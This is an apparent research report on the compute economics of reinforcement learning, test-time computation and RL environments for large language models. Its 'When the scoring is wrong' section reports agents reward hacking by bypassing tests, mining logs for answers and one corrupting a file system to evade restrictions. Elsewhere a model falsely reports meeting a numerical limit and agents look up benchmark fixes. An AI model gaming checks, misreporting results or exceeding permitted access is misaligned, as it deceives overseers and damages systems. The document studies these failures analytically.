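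Changing the reward can also overcome this obstacle. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for coming close, their models learned behaviour they had practically never shown before. This was an idealised test, because the researchers knew the answer in advance and could reward each step towards it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum that works up to problems the model cannot yet solve.

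Several recent results also contradict the claim that RL only sharpens. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems and then gave them up to 1,024 attempts at various tasks. Usually, scores on one attempt rose and coverage at 1,024 attempts fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the 14-billion-parameter base model rarely solved, the score on one attempt rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and coverage at 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent. On a set of competitive programming problems, adding 5,000 coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change in coverage.

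After RL, the 14-billion-parameter model used fewer different methods per question, an average of 2.66 instead of 3.24. But about 13 per cent of its answers used a method that had not appeared in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model would never use those methods.

Bansal and colleagues blame supervised fine-tuning for the narrowing. When they applied RL directly to a base model, it solved more grade-school problems both on one attempt and within 32. When they fine-tuned the model first, RL increased the number it solved on one attempt but reduced the number it solved within 32. Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in mathematics and still found narrowing. They allowed more attempts, which favors base models and may explain some of the difference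 between the two results.

The chess experiments give the most detailed evidence, because Shen and colleagues could see the probability a model gave to every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it brought correct moves from below 5 per cent into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely, which helps explain why pass@16 stayed flat. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise concludes that conflicting results often reflect how well the base model already suits the task.

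On this evidence, ordinary RL mostly sharpens what a model can already do, though it can also widen the range of problems the model solves when the base model rarely but sometimes succeeds. For someone buying chips, the distinction matters less than the dispute suggests, because a user would see a large enough gain in reliability as a new ability, even if the model could already do each step. Sharpening helps anyone who asks a question only once, and its benefit compounds over a long task. If a coding agent has to get 100 steps right in a row and succeeds at each one 95 per cent of the time, it finishes about 0.6 per cent of its tasks. If RL raises its reliability to 99 per cent per step, it finishes about 37 per cent.

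### How much RL developers have already done

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned by RL without supervised fine-tuning, in about 100,000 hours of H800 time. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75 per cent of the compute used to pretrain the model. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, its first reasoning model, and xAI increased its RL compute by a similar factor between Grok 3 and Grok 4. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points to a chart from xAI's launch video for Grok 4. The chart suggests that xAI used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level but were probably close.

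The final run also accounts for only part of the compute a developer uses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model with 32 billion parameters, reports that all of the model's post-training took about nine days. Its developers had to run each stage several times to find good settings, because RL theory offers less guidance than pretraining theory. The compute used for RL has kept growing since then. In August 2026, Meta said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for Muse Spark 1.2 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). The announcement does not give the size of the increase or RL's share of it.

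A developer's existing share of RL determines how expensive it is to do ten times as much.

| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Share after a tenfold increase | Rise in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 3.75% (R1-Zero) | 37.5% | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% (Grok 4, by xAI's chart) | 1,000% | 5.5 times |

A company in DeepSeek's position at the time of R1-Zero could therefore increase its RL tenfold by adding about a third to the compute it had already used on the model. A company in xAI's position would need several times the compute of all its previous training for the same increase.

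### Ord's case that RL is inefficient

Ord argues that RL has given good returns only because developers started with so little of it. He begins with two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, which show scores on the AIME mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent when the model used 100 times as much compute to answer, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent when OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for RL. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much RL. A later graph, which covers both o1 and o3, shows roughly this rate, with scores rising from 26 to 88 per cent as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

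Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Each generation of OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Other researchers' estimates suggest that a model would need about 1,000 times as much compute when answering to improve as much as it would from one such generation to the next. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as answering does, Ord concludes that the same improvement would take about a million times as much RL compute, and that no developer already at xAI's level could afford it.

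Ord's companion essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), suggests that the reason is how little information RL provides per token. Late in pretraining, a model learns perhaps 3 bits from each token. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, it learns at most 1 bit from each complete answer. Pretraining therefore provides about 30,000 times as much information per token if the answer is 10,000 tokens long, and 3 million times as much if an agent writes a million tokens. Ord acknowledges that these bit counts are upper limits, that partial credit can convey more, and that some information is worth more than the rest. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much internet text is of little use.

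In the discussion published with *How well does RL scale*, a commenter pointed out a gap in this explanation. If RL were always 30,000 times less efficient than pretraining, it would need 30,000 times as much compute to reach any given score, but each further tenfold increase in compute would still help as much as in pretraining. RL's inefficiency can explain diminishing returns only if it grows during training. Ord accepted this and suggested that longer answers might be part of the reason. R1's answers grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many updates.

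Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that letting a model think longer is often cheaper than more RL when the model can already solve the task. But it considers the evidence for Ord's 10,000-fold figure weak, because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of its o1 graphs and the slopes depend on a few points. Better methods also gain more from the same increase in compute. Epoch AI notes that Khatri and colleagues' method improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek had used, though at much smaller scales than OpenAI's. It adds that RL lets a model do some long tasks that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of thinking.

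The two sets of data differ greatly. If scores can run from 0 to 100 per cent, needing 10,000 times as much compute to get from 20 to 80 implies a steepness of about 0.3. With the steepness of about 2 that Khatri and colleagues measured, the same rise would take only four times as much compute. Part of the reason is probably that they tested their model on problems like those it had trained on. OpenAI may also have kept adding new kinds of tasks as it increased its compute. Each kind might have had a short, steep curve, and a series of such curves could look like a single long, shallow one.

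Even on Ord's figures, extra RL is worthwhile for a company that has done little of it. A rise of 60 points over four tenfold increases in RL averages 15 points per increase when the model's score is in the middle of the test's range. Ten times R1-Zero's original RL would have taken a million H800-hours. The roughly 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received in August 2026 provide that many chip-hours in just over four days, though a real run would take longer because each update has to wait for the one before.

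R1-Zero dates from January 2025, and DeepSeek has probably used up some of that room for improvement since then with its separate RL runs for each field. A low share of RL is also an imperfect guide to how much a company could gain from more. The company may have done little RL because it lacked chips, in which case a shipment would help at once. But it may also have run short of tasks that were hard enough to learn from and could be scored automatically, in which case its model would gain little from more RL.

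## What can new chips add without further training?

A finished model usually gives better answers when it can compute for longer, so new chips can improve the answers users get without further training. But a model's best answer to one hard question rarely takes more than a few hundred chips, which most developers of large models already have. A large shipment mainly lets the owner give more users, agents and experiments the amount of computation that it could previously give only a few.

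### How a model uses extra computation

The simplest method is to have the model write out more reasoning before it answers. Many developers now let users control this with an effort level, from "low" to "max". A user can also have the model attempt a question many times and keep one of the answers.

In search, the model writes several possible next steps, a program or another model scores the partial solutions, and the model continues only the promising ones. This avoids spending computation on finishing attempts that began badly, but scoring takes computation too, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that counting only the finished answers leaves it out. Partial solutions are also hard to judge. A test suite can check a finished program, but *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that a checker of finished work does not automatically help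 to choose between intermediate steps.

Developers also run teams of agents. A lead agent divides a job into parts, gives each part to a subagent and combines the results. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's newest model can coordinate more than a thousand subagents and work on an engineering problem for days.

### Many attempts, and the problem of choosing one

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5 per cent, 20 attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give 99.4 per cent.

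This formula overestimates how many tasks a model will solve when the tasks differ in difficulty. If a model succeeds on 10 per cent of its attempts at half the tasks and never solves the rest, its average success rate is also 5 per cent, but 100 attempts at each task would solve only about half of them. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that differences in difficulty always lower the result.

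The attempts are also useful only if there is a way to recognise a correct one. Tests can do this for code, and proof checkers can for formal mathematics. For most other questions, the usual method is to take the most common answer or have another model score the answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that, with enough attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose above 95 per cent, but the share on which either method chose a correct answer stopped rising before 100 attempts and remained much lower.

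Bay and Yearick measured the same gap by having a small Llama model attempt each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27 per cent of the time. At least one of the 256 attempts was right for 88 per cent of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45 per cent, and that share hardly rose after 64 attempts. More votes can even make the result worse. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, a vote among thousands of attempts will almost certainly choose the wrong answer.

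A model trained to choose among attempts does not necessarily pick more correct answers when it has more attempts to choose from. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share of hard problems with at least one correct answer from 60 to 69 per cent, but the trained selection method picked a correct answer for about 38 per cent of those problems in both cases.

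A checker that is usually right still sets a limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a checker by two numbers, the probability τ that it accepts a correct answer and the probability f that it accepts a wrong one. If the user takes the first answer that passes, the chance that it is correct is

pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f).

If a model answers correctly 5 per cent of the time (p), and the checker accepts 90 per cent of correct answers (τ) and 5 per cent of wrong ones (f), then 49 per cent of accepted answers are correct. With twenty attempts, the chance of returning a correct accepted answer is about 42 per cent, and more attempts cannot raise it above 49 per cent. If the checker accepts only 1 per cent of wrong answers, the limit rises to 83 per cent. A company with new chips may therefore gain more from a better checker than from more attempts.

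### What current models gain from more effort

The UK's AI Security Institute tested how scores change when models can use far more tokens than usual (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). It gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, larger token budgets on five tests. The table shows the average gains. Its last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, because the budgets grew by very different factors.

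| Test | Tokens allowed per attempt | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
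| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

More computation evidently helps some kinds of work much more than others. The Terminal-Bench gain looks small only because its budget grew by little more than a third, but such a narrow range is weak evidence about what a tenfold increase would do. The FrontierMath figure comes from 12 problems and varied widely between models.

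These scores also count a task as solved if any of the model's submissions was right, even when the model could not identify it. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 without that feedback. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the share of questions with a correct answer from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63 to 65 per cent on FrontierMath. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, because they made better use of a single long run.

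Raising a model's effort setting brings similarly uneven returns. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at all five effort levels on its index, which combines several tests. The model scored 58 at low effort with 13.1 million output tokens, and 66 at max effort with 143.7 million. At the second-highest level, it scored 65 and cost $2.72 per task. Max effort added one point and cost $1.04 more per task.

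Models sometimes fail at higher effort on tasks they solved at lower effort. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared eight models at different effort levels in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from its second-highest setting to its highest on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. They ran each task only once per level, so chance may explain much of this. The extra cost is clearer, since on tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

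Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort also came from finding published answers. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, an agent could find the official fix in a project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75 per cent at the highest. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at the highest effort fell from 77 to 59 per cent.

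The software around the model can matter more than effort or chips. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to discover by playing. In the standard version of the test, the model can keep only the notes it writes. OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Effort | Standard software | OpenAI's software |
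|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

More effort raised the score greatly with the standard software but made little difference with OpenAI's. With the standard software, the max setting also cost the least of any in the table, probably because better reasoning saved moves. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that after similar changes, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about three times as high with a sixth of the output tokens. For that task, the changes freed as much capacity for generating text as a sixfold increase in chips would have added.

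Extra computation also cannot give a model every ability it lacks. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 models and found that accuracy rose with longer reasoning and then levelled off, though it levelled off later on hard tests than on easy ones. Longer reasoning did not solve problems that were beyond a model's ability.

### The best answer and the number of answers

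To see how few chips one hard question needs, take a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.6 terabytes and fit on 16 H200s, with about 650 gigabytes left for KV caches. Suppose those 16 chips can work on 50 long requests at once. (The true number depends on the length of the requests and the speed that users expect.)

| Work done at the same time | H200s needed |
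|---|---|
| 1 request | 16, with room for 49 others |
| 100 attempts at one question | 32 |
| A team of 1,000 agents | 320 |
| 10,000 attempts at one question | 3,200 |
| About 310,000 requests | 100,000 |

A developer with a few thousand good chips can therefore already get close to the best answer its model can give. Another 100,000 chips would also do little to speed up one line of reasoning, because each token depends on the ones before it. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 at max effort took an average of 36 minutes and 103 turns to finish an office-work task. With more chips, a developer could run many more such tasks at once, but each would take about as long.

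Very rare successes are a partial exception. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in 10,000, it has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 63 per cent chance within 10,000. Thousands of chips could make those attempts in the time one attempt takes, although a smaller cluster could make them over several weeks. Either way, this works only with a very reliable checker. OpenAI used computation this way on a large scale in 2024, when its largest run of the o3 model on an earlier ARC test used about 172 times as much as the smaller run, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

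The main exception is a company that has been rationing high effort because it is short of chips. Its users might have only the low setting, while its researchers use max for a few tests. If its model behaved like Fable 5.1, moving every user from low to max would take about 11 times the output tokens and raise the score from 58 to 66. That 8-point gain is twice the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 at max effort. Outsiders would see the service suddenly improve, even though the model had not changed and the company's researchers had already seen those results.

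Some models would need a smaller increase. Artificial Analysis (2026) puts the cost of GPT-6 Astra at $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at max, about four times as much. Moonshot's search for inference capacity suggests that at least one Chinese developer has been short of chips to serve its models.

A company can also reserve high effort for the tasks that need it. Sun and colleagues had models try every task at the lowest effort first, then repeat it at the highest only if an outside check found a failure. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success on Terminal-Bench from 83.0 to 88.6 per cent and cut the cost by 17 per cent. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, success rose from 73.0 to 84.3 per cent and the cost fell by 30 per cent. The method works only where a reliable check exists. When models chose their own effort level from the task description, they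 did not consistently do better than a random choice.

### Writing training data

Developers can also use new inference chips to generate examples for later training. The model attempts a large set of problems, a checker discards the attempts that seem wrong, and the developer uses the rest for midtraining or supervised fine-tuning. This is the first step in the loop that Somala describes.

The chips could generate enough text. An H20 can generate up to about 1,600 tokens a second with a 32-billion-parameter model. At half that speed, 10,000 H20s would generate nearly 700 billion tokens a day. If only a tenth passed the checks, a week would still yield about 480 billion tokens, comparable to the hundreds of billions that Nvidia used for midtraining. Training the same model on those tokens would take about 9 × 10²² operations, or less than three days on 1,000 H800s running at 40 per cent of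 their peak speed.

The quality of the text is harder to ensure. The formula for an imperfect checker also gives the share of accepted solutions that are correct. With the same checker as before, which accepts 90 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones, the results are:

| How often the model solves the problem | Share of accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
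| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 15% |

The problems that the model rarely solves could teach it the most, but they also produce the most misleading examples. More chips would produce more useful examples and more misleading ones. Extra attempts also tend to repeat one another. In the Llama data that Bay and Yearick analysed, the 256 answers to a typical problem were about as varied as 13 distinct answers that were equally common.

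Synthetic data therefore helps most in fields with strict checks, such as programming with thorough tests, or when a stronger model writes examples for a weaker one. In the second case, new chips could help a company's smaller models catch up with its best one without improving the best one.

### Running AI agents on research

The other indirect route is to have agents do some AI development. An agent can propose a change to a training method, write the code, start an experiment and interpret the result. More inference chips let a company run more of these agents.

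Current models can do a good deal of this work. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is well suited to research loops of measuring something, trying a change and improving the result, and that it runs ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system to see how much it mattered. Fable 5.2 completed 74.6 per cent of the scientific tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 52.6 per cent for Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had changed a 50-million-line codebase at the payments company Stripe in a day, a job that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand.

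These are a developer's accounts of its own products, and they measure finished tasks rather than how much sooner the next model arrives. Codebase migrations also suit agents unusually well because they divide into many similar parts that existing tests can check. Fable 5.2 succeeded on only 41.3 per cent of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Sun and colleagues' results point to particular difficulties for research. GPT-5.6 Sol's growing tendency to look up existing fixes would not help with a question that nobody has answered. Agents also checked their own work more at high effort, but the checks could miss the actual requirement. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at its highest effort that its result met a numerical limit, but an outside test showed that it did not. The low-effort run passed the test. A research team without such a test might build on the mistaken result.

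More agents do not bring a proportional increase in independent ideas, either. Bay and Yearick cite a study in which nine different models acted as judges and made such similar mistakes that they were worth only about two independent judges. Copies of a single model may well share even more of their mistakes.

Experiments limit the gain further. Suppose thinking and programming take 60 days of a 100-day project, and experiments take the other 40. If agents do the thinking and programming five times as fast, the project takes 52 days, so it goes about 1.9 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. Better ideas could reduce the number of experiments, but a large group of agents could propose many more experiments than the company has chips to run. H20s would do little to ease that shortage, since they are slow at training.

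### How soon each use can begin

Copying even a very large model to new servers takes only minutes over a fast link. The table gives rough estimates for a company whose servers are already running and whose software supports their chips.

| Use | When it can begin | When the benefit appears |
|---|---|---|
| More users or higher effort | Within days | At once |
| Many attempts with selection | Within days if a checker exists | At once |
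| Larger teams of agents | Within days or weeks | As the agents finish jobs |
| Synthetic training data | Within days | After filtering, training and testing, probably weeks or months later |
| Agents doing research | Within days or weeks | After successful experiments, probably months later |

An unfamiliar type of chip takes longer to put into use. Engineers have to decide how to divide the model among the chips, which number formats to use and how many requests to process together. They may also need new versions of the low-level programs that perform the model's calculations, and they have to check that the answers are as good as before. Much of this software already exists for another Nvidia chip, but moving to a different manufacturer's chips could take months.

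Each use also requires something different from the serving software. Longer reasoning needs more memory per request, so a server that handled 50 short requests may have room for far fewer long ones. For search, the software should store the shared beginning of several branches only once, to avoid recomputing its KV cache for each branch. For agents, it should keep the cache between turns, especially on H20s. If a company divides reading and writing between H800s and H20s, the software has to move caches between the two groups fast enough to keep both busy.

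## What besides chips must be ready before reinforcement learning can expand?

A company can start using new chips to answer users within days of receiving them. To expand reinforcement learning, it also needs tasks for the model to attempt, a reliable way to score its attempts, ordinary computers to run the environments, electricity, and engineers who can keep a large run stable. The largest labs already have most of these. Other companies usually take longest to obtain good tasks, buildings with enough power, and experience.

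| Input | Rough time to obtain it from nothing | Does money shorten the wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made tasks and environments | Days or weeks | Yes |
| New tasks with reliable scoring | Months | Partly, because checking is slow |
| Ordinary processors | Days to rent, perhaps months to buy | Yes |
| Sandbox software | Weeks or months | Partly |
| Space with power and cooling | Weeks in an existing site, a year or more in a new one | Only if someone has spare capacity |
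| A stable large-scale RL system | Months or longer | Partly |

Companies seldom publish these times, so most of the table is inference from the evidence below.

### Tasks that the model sometimes solves

A model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build training environments. Several wanted a model to pass a new task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested a developer might drop a task once the pass rate reaches about 70 per cent. A model therefore runs out of useful tasks as it improves, and a run that goes three times as fast needs new ones three times as soon.

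Extra chips allow more attempts at each task, which may make some harder tasks usable and helps sort tasks by difficulty. Trying each of 100,000 tasks 64 times, at 30,000 tokens per attempt, would take about 190 billion tokens. At the speed assumed earlier for a 32-billion-parameter model, 10,000 H20s could generate them in about seven hours.

A large run needs many tasks. The earlier example run, with 1,000 updates of 1,568 prompts each, could use up to about 1.6 million different tasks. If it used each task ten times, it would need about 157,000. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and up to $20,000 for rare, complex software tasks. At $1,000 each, 157,000 tasks would cost $157 million, compared with $200 million for 10,000 H200s at $20,000 each.

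The software around the tasks can cost extra. SemiAnalysis reports that a website copy used to train agents often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000, though a single copy can support hundreds of tasks.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay for better tasks because they use so much computation on each one. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, the computation for that task costs $480 per run, or $2,400 over five runs. Mechanize sells environments, so it has a stake in this argument, and $15 per million tokens is closer to what developers charge customers than to what they pay to run their own chips. But the argument still holds at a lower price, because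 a faulty task wastes the computation used on it.

### Who supplies them

SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies that sell environments. The largest data suppliers now sell them too. Mercor, an American company that hires experts to write and judge training material, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier. Developers of large models paid 91 per cent of that. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) gives these revenue figures, citing The Information. Environments account for only part of the revenue, but in July Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that designs them. In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised another $750 million.

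Estimates of what individual labs spend vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* put Anthropic's actual spending with coding and computer-use suppliers at tens of millions a year, and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Wing VC invests in this market, and *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists it among one supplier's backers. Even the higher figure is small next to OpenAI's projected $19 billion of research computing in 2026, so a leading lab can easily afford more tasks.

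Getting more tasks without losing quality is harder. An environment company's founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is the main bottleneck. Contractors may have a language model write the tasks, and a lab researcher complained of many hastily made website copies too buggy to use.

Chinese labs mostly build their own environments because they find the quality of outside suppliers poor, according to tomwong001's *The data industry is still immature*. These are one person's notes, but DeepSeek, the best-documented Chinese lab, does build its own. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI agents build the environments by setting up software inside a sandbox and saving the result as the starting point for training rollouts. A separate internal system checks the quality. This replaces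 much of the human labour with inference, which new chips can supply. Chinese labs may also gain an outside source. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is seeking Chinese model developers as customers.

### When the scoring is wrong

RL reinforces whatever scores well, including cheating. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a coding task, of which two fix the bug, two pass the tests without fixing it, and the rest fail. All four passing attempts score 1, so each has an advantage of +0.75 over the group average, and the update reinforces the cheating as strongly as the real fixes. If the cheating is easier to repeat, it will probably become the model's usual approach, and more chips would only make that happen sooner.

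Developers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that resistance to it was the most important quality of an environment. At Amazon, Yan and colleagues found that an agent had used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, so their system now excludes such files when it grades a solution. DeepSeek's agents searched system logs for leftover answers and installed newer versions of software packages that already contained the function they were supposed to write. After DeepSeek restricted access to some files, one agent corrupted the file system and shut it down while trying to get around the restriction.

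Scoring can also fail without cheating. Yan and colleagues took 500 reference solutions from a standard set of software bugs and graded them under different conditions. Fifteen got different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox had no internet access. In two tasks, a solution that made no changes to the code passed.

A simple automatic check before training catches some of these faults by confirming that the reference solution passes and an empty one fails. This takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task, so 10,000 sandboxes could check 100,000 tasks in about an hour. But the check can't find every way to cheat, and one founder told Barber and Denain that making a task robust takes many rounds of revision. A company that rushes from a few thousand tasks to hundreds of thousands could easily use its new chips to train bad behavior into the model.

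### Thousands of sandboxes at once

Every rollout of a coding agent needs its own sandbox, because the agent changes files and installs software, which would interfere with other attempts. The sandbox also has to stay open while the model is writing. In Amazon's runs, sandboxes spent 74 to 91 per cent of their time waiting for the model's next action.

Yan and colleagues counted 3.1 million sandboxes over two weeks in October 2026, for 122 training runs that used at most 432 AI chips at once. As many as 11,858 sandboxes were open at the same time. Demand came in bursts. Requests averaged 1.8 a second in one group of runs but reached 132 in a single second when two runs started together. The team had first used a ready-made Amazon service, which by default allowed 1,000 sessions at once and did not accept custom software images. Even after Amazon raised some limits, rollouts timed out, so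 the team built its own system.

The number of processors needed to run sandboxes depends heavily on the software. Amazon's system reserves two virtual processors, usually equal to one physical core, and 8 gigabytes of memory for each sandbox. DeepSeek found that about 90 per cent of its sandboxes used no more than 5 per cent of the processor time requested for them, so it lets many of them share a core.

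| | Amazon's reservation | DeepSeek at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes per physical core | about 1 | about 13 |
| Memory per sandbox | 8 GB | about 0.7 GB |
| Cores for a job with 32,000 sandboxes | 32,000 | about 2,500 |

DeepSeek's average includes some very light sandboxes, so the comparison makes DeepSeek look more efficient than it is. Even so, its largest single jobs use 32,000 sandboxes, which would fit on about 14 of its servers at its average density. Those servers would cost little compared with thousands of AI chips.

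Storage takes more planning. In one week, DeepSeek's sandboxes used more than 130 terabytes of software images, and most images served only a few sandboxes in any one job. Its system therefore fetches only the parts of an image that a sandbox reads, typically 4 to 13 per cent. In a test with 8,192 sandboxes, all tasks finished in about 35 minutes this way, compared with more than an hour when each machine downloaded full images first. Image downloads also caused RollArt's environment failures.

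A lab can get processors sooner by spending more. DeepSeek, for example, rents 200 cloud machines per unit to help with peaks in demand. Data-centre processors have become harder to buy because AI agents have sharply increased demand for them, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*. In *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers*, James (2026) describes price rises of more than 40 per cent and deals that guarantee Chinese buyers a quantity for about a year, but not a price. A company without such a deal may have to pay much more or wait, though a lab that packs its sandboxes as tightly as DeepSeek doesn't need many new processors.

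### Power, cooling and buildings

Unlike a pretraining cluster, rollout servers can go into service a few at a time and in several places, so a company can use spare space in its existing data centres. Each server still needs a lot of power. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the H100 at 700 watts, and the H200 draws the same. If the rest of the server, the network and the cooling double that, a server with eight H200s needs about 11 kilowatts, and 100,000 H200s need about 140 megawatts. The 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong would need about 840 megawatts, which helps explain why buyers have not switched them on there.

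New sites of that size take years. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which the data-centre company TeraWulf reported in July 2026. TeraWulf will deliver the capacity in stages across 2027 and 2028, so the last of it may arrive more than two years after the filing.

Installation is much faster once a building has power. Nvidia announced in October 2024 that xAI had built its 100,000-chip Colossus cluster in 122 days and had begun training 19 days after the first rack arrived. This was exceptionally fast, and training began before the whole cluster was running, but it suggests that servers can go from delivery to useful work in weeks if everything else is ready. Rollout servers should take no longer, because they need less networking.

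Paying more helps mainly when capacity already exists. Anthropic, for example, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use two existing data-centre clusters. A buyer that owns chips but has no site must budget for much more than servers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, so every $3 spent on servers comes with another $2 in other costs.

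### Keeping a large run going

The founder of an RL environment company told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning because large-scale RL systems are hard to get working. Many faults appear only at scale. In one of Amazon's stress tests, cancelled requests left thousands of unwanted sandboxes running. In another check, all six sandboxes that were supposed to be offline could reach the internet.

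DeepSeek often interrupts training jobs so that other work can use the chips. In earlier versions of its system, an interruption also stopped the program that ran the agent, while the sandbox stayed open, and the software had to reconstruct the rollout from a log of commands. Starting with DeepSeek-V4.1, that program runs on ordinary processors outside the training job, so a rollout can wait for the chips and then continue. Agents also caused accidental damage. One crashed its machine's operating system by searching every file for a piece of text.

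More engineers can't remove all the delay. A fault that appears only after several days of training, as in INTELLECT-3's early runs, takes several days to reproduce however many people work on it. A new entrant can avoid some of these problems by copying others' software. Yan and colleagues plan to release the main parts of their system, and *InfiX-V1* (2026) used sandboxes that its developers and their partners built from existing frameworks. But a company that copies software must still find settings that keep its own model stable, which is why Olmo 3's developers had to repeat each stage of training.

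Chips from a different manufacturer would require more engineering work. Blablová and Rahman report that Chinese developers find Huawei's software unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their training code from Nvidia's software. That was in July 2025, and Huawei's software may have improved since.

### Labs that may lack only chips

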